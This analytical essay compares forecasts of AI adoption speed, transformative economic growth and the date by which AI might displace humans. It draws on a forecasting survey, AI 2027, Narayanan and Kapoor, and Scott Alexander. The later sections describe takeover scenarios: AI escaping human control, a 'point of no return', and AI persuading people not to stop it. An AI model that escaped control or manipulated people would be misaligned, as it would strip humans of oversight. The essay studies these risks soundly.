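Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to learn from what happens when people use each generation of AI. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption would also delay powerful AI itself, because developers would lack the experience they need for the next advance. Even so, several decades of gradual progress could fit within the forecast's 77 years.

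In November 2025, the two teams set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk magazine also published. They still disagree about the long run. The *AI 2027* team expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual growth, as with earlier innovations.

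Their expectations for the next few years are much closer. According to a summary of the article, Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI will remain a fairly normal tool unless someone develops a strong form of AGI. They expect AI to reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine work through at least 2029, partly because of rare errors. Recent FrontierMath scores suggest that the benchmark forecast may come true early.

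The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong to, has also replied to the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of the essay's claims, beginning with the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. As the project reads them, Kapoor and Narayanan think safety concerns might stop people from using AI for decades.

Scott Alexander estimates this delay in a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster than the computer did at a similar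 stage.

The argument for a short gap is that AI could do much of the work of adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s had to find technicians, security specialists and people to write custom software. A sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs and also plan the training of the company's staff. If earlier technologies spread slowly because skilled people were scarce, their history is a poor guide to how fast AI would spread, since AI could supply the skilled labor.

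Regulation could cause other delays, however. AI could write an application to approve a new medical procedure in minutes, but a regulator might still want to follow patients for two years. Alexander considers regulation a very strong reason to expect a longer gap, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. He doubts that it would hold AI back indefinitely, because AI can start in jobs that need no approval and build a track record there. He estimates that regulation delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

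The argument for quick adoption is therefore strongest for office work in lightly regulated businesses, and weaker for medicine, courts and government. Evidence up to late 2026 partly supports both sides. AI companies' revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected, but AI still had no large effect on GDP or employment. Customers evidently buy AI quickly but may take much longer to reorganize their work around it.

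Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that people will have time to respond to AI's dangers. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take only four years to go from human level to surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields, so he thinks this will probably happen before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Vincent argued similarly in 2023 that growth might stay gradual even as AI approached very dangerous capabilities, because companies take a long time to roll out new systems.

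### From wide use to transformative growth

Participants also estimated the probability of transformative growth, meaning world GDP at more than 115% of its highest earlier level, by the end of 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. Forecasts ranged from 15% to 75% in the concerned group and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the skeptics, so every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

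This gap could in principle come from different arrival dates, since powerful AI that arrives in 2085 can't raise growth before 2070. An upper limit on the chance of such growth, given that powerful AI has arrived, helps to test this:

P(growth by 2070, given arrival by 2070) ≤ P(growth by 2070) / P(arrival by 2070).

Suppose a skeptic gives a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2070 and a 2% chance of transformative growth. The chance of transformative growth if powerful AI arrives is then at most 4%, and it is lower if some of the 2% comes from growth without powerful AI.

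If transformative growth requires powerful AI, the concerned group's forecasts imply that the chance of growth given arrival by 2070 is at least about 49%. That is the 43% chance of growth divided by the 88% chance of arrival by 2100, which the chance of arrival by 2070 can't exceed. If the chance of arrival by 2070 were 75%, the figure would be 57%.

Timing could explain this difference only if the skeptics held an extreme view of it. A skeptic who accepted the concerned group's 49%, but still gave 2% for growth by 2070, would have to give powerful AI about a 4% chance of arriving by then. To reach 90% by 2100, that skeptic would have to place almost all of the probability in the last 30 years of the century.

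These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The two groups' estimates of the chance of growth if powerful AI arrives may even have overlapped. Dean, the skeptic who gave growth an 11.2% chance, could have put that estimate as high as 22% if he also gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070. A concerned participant who gave 15% for growth and 88% for arrival could have put it at only 17%.

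Limited deployment explains only a little of the remaining gap. If the skeptics' 23% chance of non-use also applied to 2070, a skeptic with a 50% arrival forecast would give about a 38% chance that powerful AI was in wide use by then. If that skeptic gave transformative growth a 2% chance, the implied chance of such growth given wide use would still be only about 5%.

The speed of adoption matters more, because the question is about growth in a single year. Suppose powerful AI eventually makes the world economy 20 times larger, the maximum in one of the earlier examples with a long tail of human tasks. The table shows the average growth rate if that gain is spread over different periods.

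| Time taken for a 20-fold gain | Average growth from AI |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% a year |
| 40 years | 8% a year |
| 60 years | 5% a year |

Growth could exceed its average in some years, so the middle row doesn't rule out crossing the threshold. A smaller gain would have to come sooner to average 15% a year, within about nine years if the tail limited output to 3.6 times its old level. A skeptic can therefore expect powerful AI to make the world many times richer but still think transformative growth is unlikely.

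To isolate this disagreement, a survey should first specify AI's capabilities and then ask how those capabilities would affect the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of economists does this in its fast scenario, so differences in economic forecasts for that scenario can't come from different expectations about AI's progress.

The 2023 growth question counted production on other planets but excluded production by AI outside human control. If AI escaped human control in 2045 and then built factories across the deserts, their output would not count. The concerned group's 43% may therefore understate how productive its members expected AI to become.

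The rule helps explain why participants disagreed about what transformative growth would mean for safety. If such growth happened, ten of the 22 would have raised their forecast of an AI catastrophe, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Stella, from the concerned group, took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control very capable AI, so she gave a 1% chance of catastrophe with the growth and 19.8% without it. Vincent gave 60% with it and 13.9% without it, because he thought economically useful AI and catastrophically dangerous AI would have much in common.

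The concerned group expected larger benefits as well as larger dangers. Its median forecast was a 38% chance that in 2100 people will have deployed powerful AI and those in the median country will rate their lives above 8 out of 10. The skeptics' median was 13.5%. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, with a rating of about 5.7. The skeptics gave a 25.5% chance to a world with deployed AI and ratings between 4 and 8, a range that includes the 2023 level, while the concerned group gave it 10%. The skeptics generally expected powerful AI to change people's lives less, for better or worse.

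### When AI would be in control

The last step is AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future. To count, AI also had to have "as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species" in 2023. The median date for this was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

That standard is very demanding. People decide where wolves may live and which cattle may breed, and the animals have no way to remove them from power. If AI managed most of the world's companies but human owners could still replace it, it would probably not qualify.

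A forecaster could expect AI to meet the standard without expecting a disaster. One skeptic would have been very surprised if vastly superintelligent AI did not take power, but expected it to learn human values from its training data and earlier AI systems.

The concerned group's median member expected AI to displace humans by 2045 but gave less than an even chance of transformative growth by 2070. The rule about human control may reconcile these forecasts. An AI that had displaced humans would hardly be under their control, so the growth question would exclude what it produced.

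The skeptics' two reservations, about physical capabilities and the long tail of human tasks, can't easily account for a gap of 405 years. Suppose a skeptic expects powerful AI in 2070, already later than the concerned group's date for losing control. Adding 40 years for robots to catch up and another 50 for adoption brings the date to 2160. The long tail would still have to account for the remaining 290 years, and probably more, since robots and adoption would likely advance at the same time.

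The long tail of work that still needs people could last that long only if it shrank very slowly. If 5% of work still needed people in 2070 and that share fell by 1% a year, it would take about 390 years to reach 0.1%. But this would be a drastic slowdown after AI had surpassed people in 95% of domains in less than a century.

The share of work that people do is also a poor measure of their control. Shareholders who do none of a company's work may still be able to dismiss its managers. Similarly, people might keep control over AI that does nearly everything, or lose control to AI that still needs them for a few jobs. The jobs left to people would protect human control only if they included decisions that AI couldn't take over or get around.

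Other beliefs explain the skeptics' dates better. Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics gave more weight to futures in which AI remains a tool, like the internet, and has no aims of its own. Some thought that people or other AI systems would keep capable AI under control. Some expected people and AI to merge gradually, which would leave no separate AI to displace anyone. Others thought civilization might collapse and recover, after which the survivors would control AI or decide not to build it. Most of these situations could last indefinitely, so they explain an answer of "never" better than a delay in robotics does.

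The gap of 405 years also makes the disagreement look more precise than it is. Each answer is presumably the year by which a participant thought displacement was more likely than not, so a small difference in probability can move it by centuries. For example, a forecaster who gives a 45% chance of displacement by 2100, and a 0.03% chance in each later year if it hasn't happened yet, reaches 50% around 2418. One who gives a 55% chance by 2100 reaches 50% before the end of this century.

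One participant in each group didn't answer this question, so each group gave ten answers. If the researchers averaged the two middle answers, the skeptics' median of 2450 could be the midpoint between 2400 and 2500, or between 2150 and 2750. The three answers of "never" would rank after every date in either case. The median is good evidence that most skeptics did not expect AI to displace humans this century, but weak evidence about which later century they had in mind.

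The concerned group's median date of 2045 depends on control passing to AI soon after it becomes capable enough. Alexander's post defines a "point of no return" as the time after which people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after AGI, and a 75% chance that it comes within 50 years. Adding ten years to his median date of 2034 for AGI gives 2044, close to the concerned group's 2045. The comparison is only partial, because an AI could pass this point without yet having the power that the study's question required.

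Alexander thinks AI could reach the point of no return before people have deployed it widely if it became superhumanly good at persuasion and convinced them not to stop it. Wide adoption could also lead there if AI ran so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate against it. Among the skeptics, Kim suggested that AI systems concerned with their own survival would want to stop others from developing deadly rivals, and James expected people to build AI that searches for dangerous AI. These defenses might prevent either outcome, but only if some capable systems stayed on people's side, which the concerned group was much less willing to assume.
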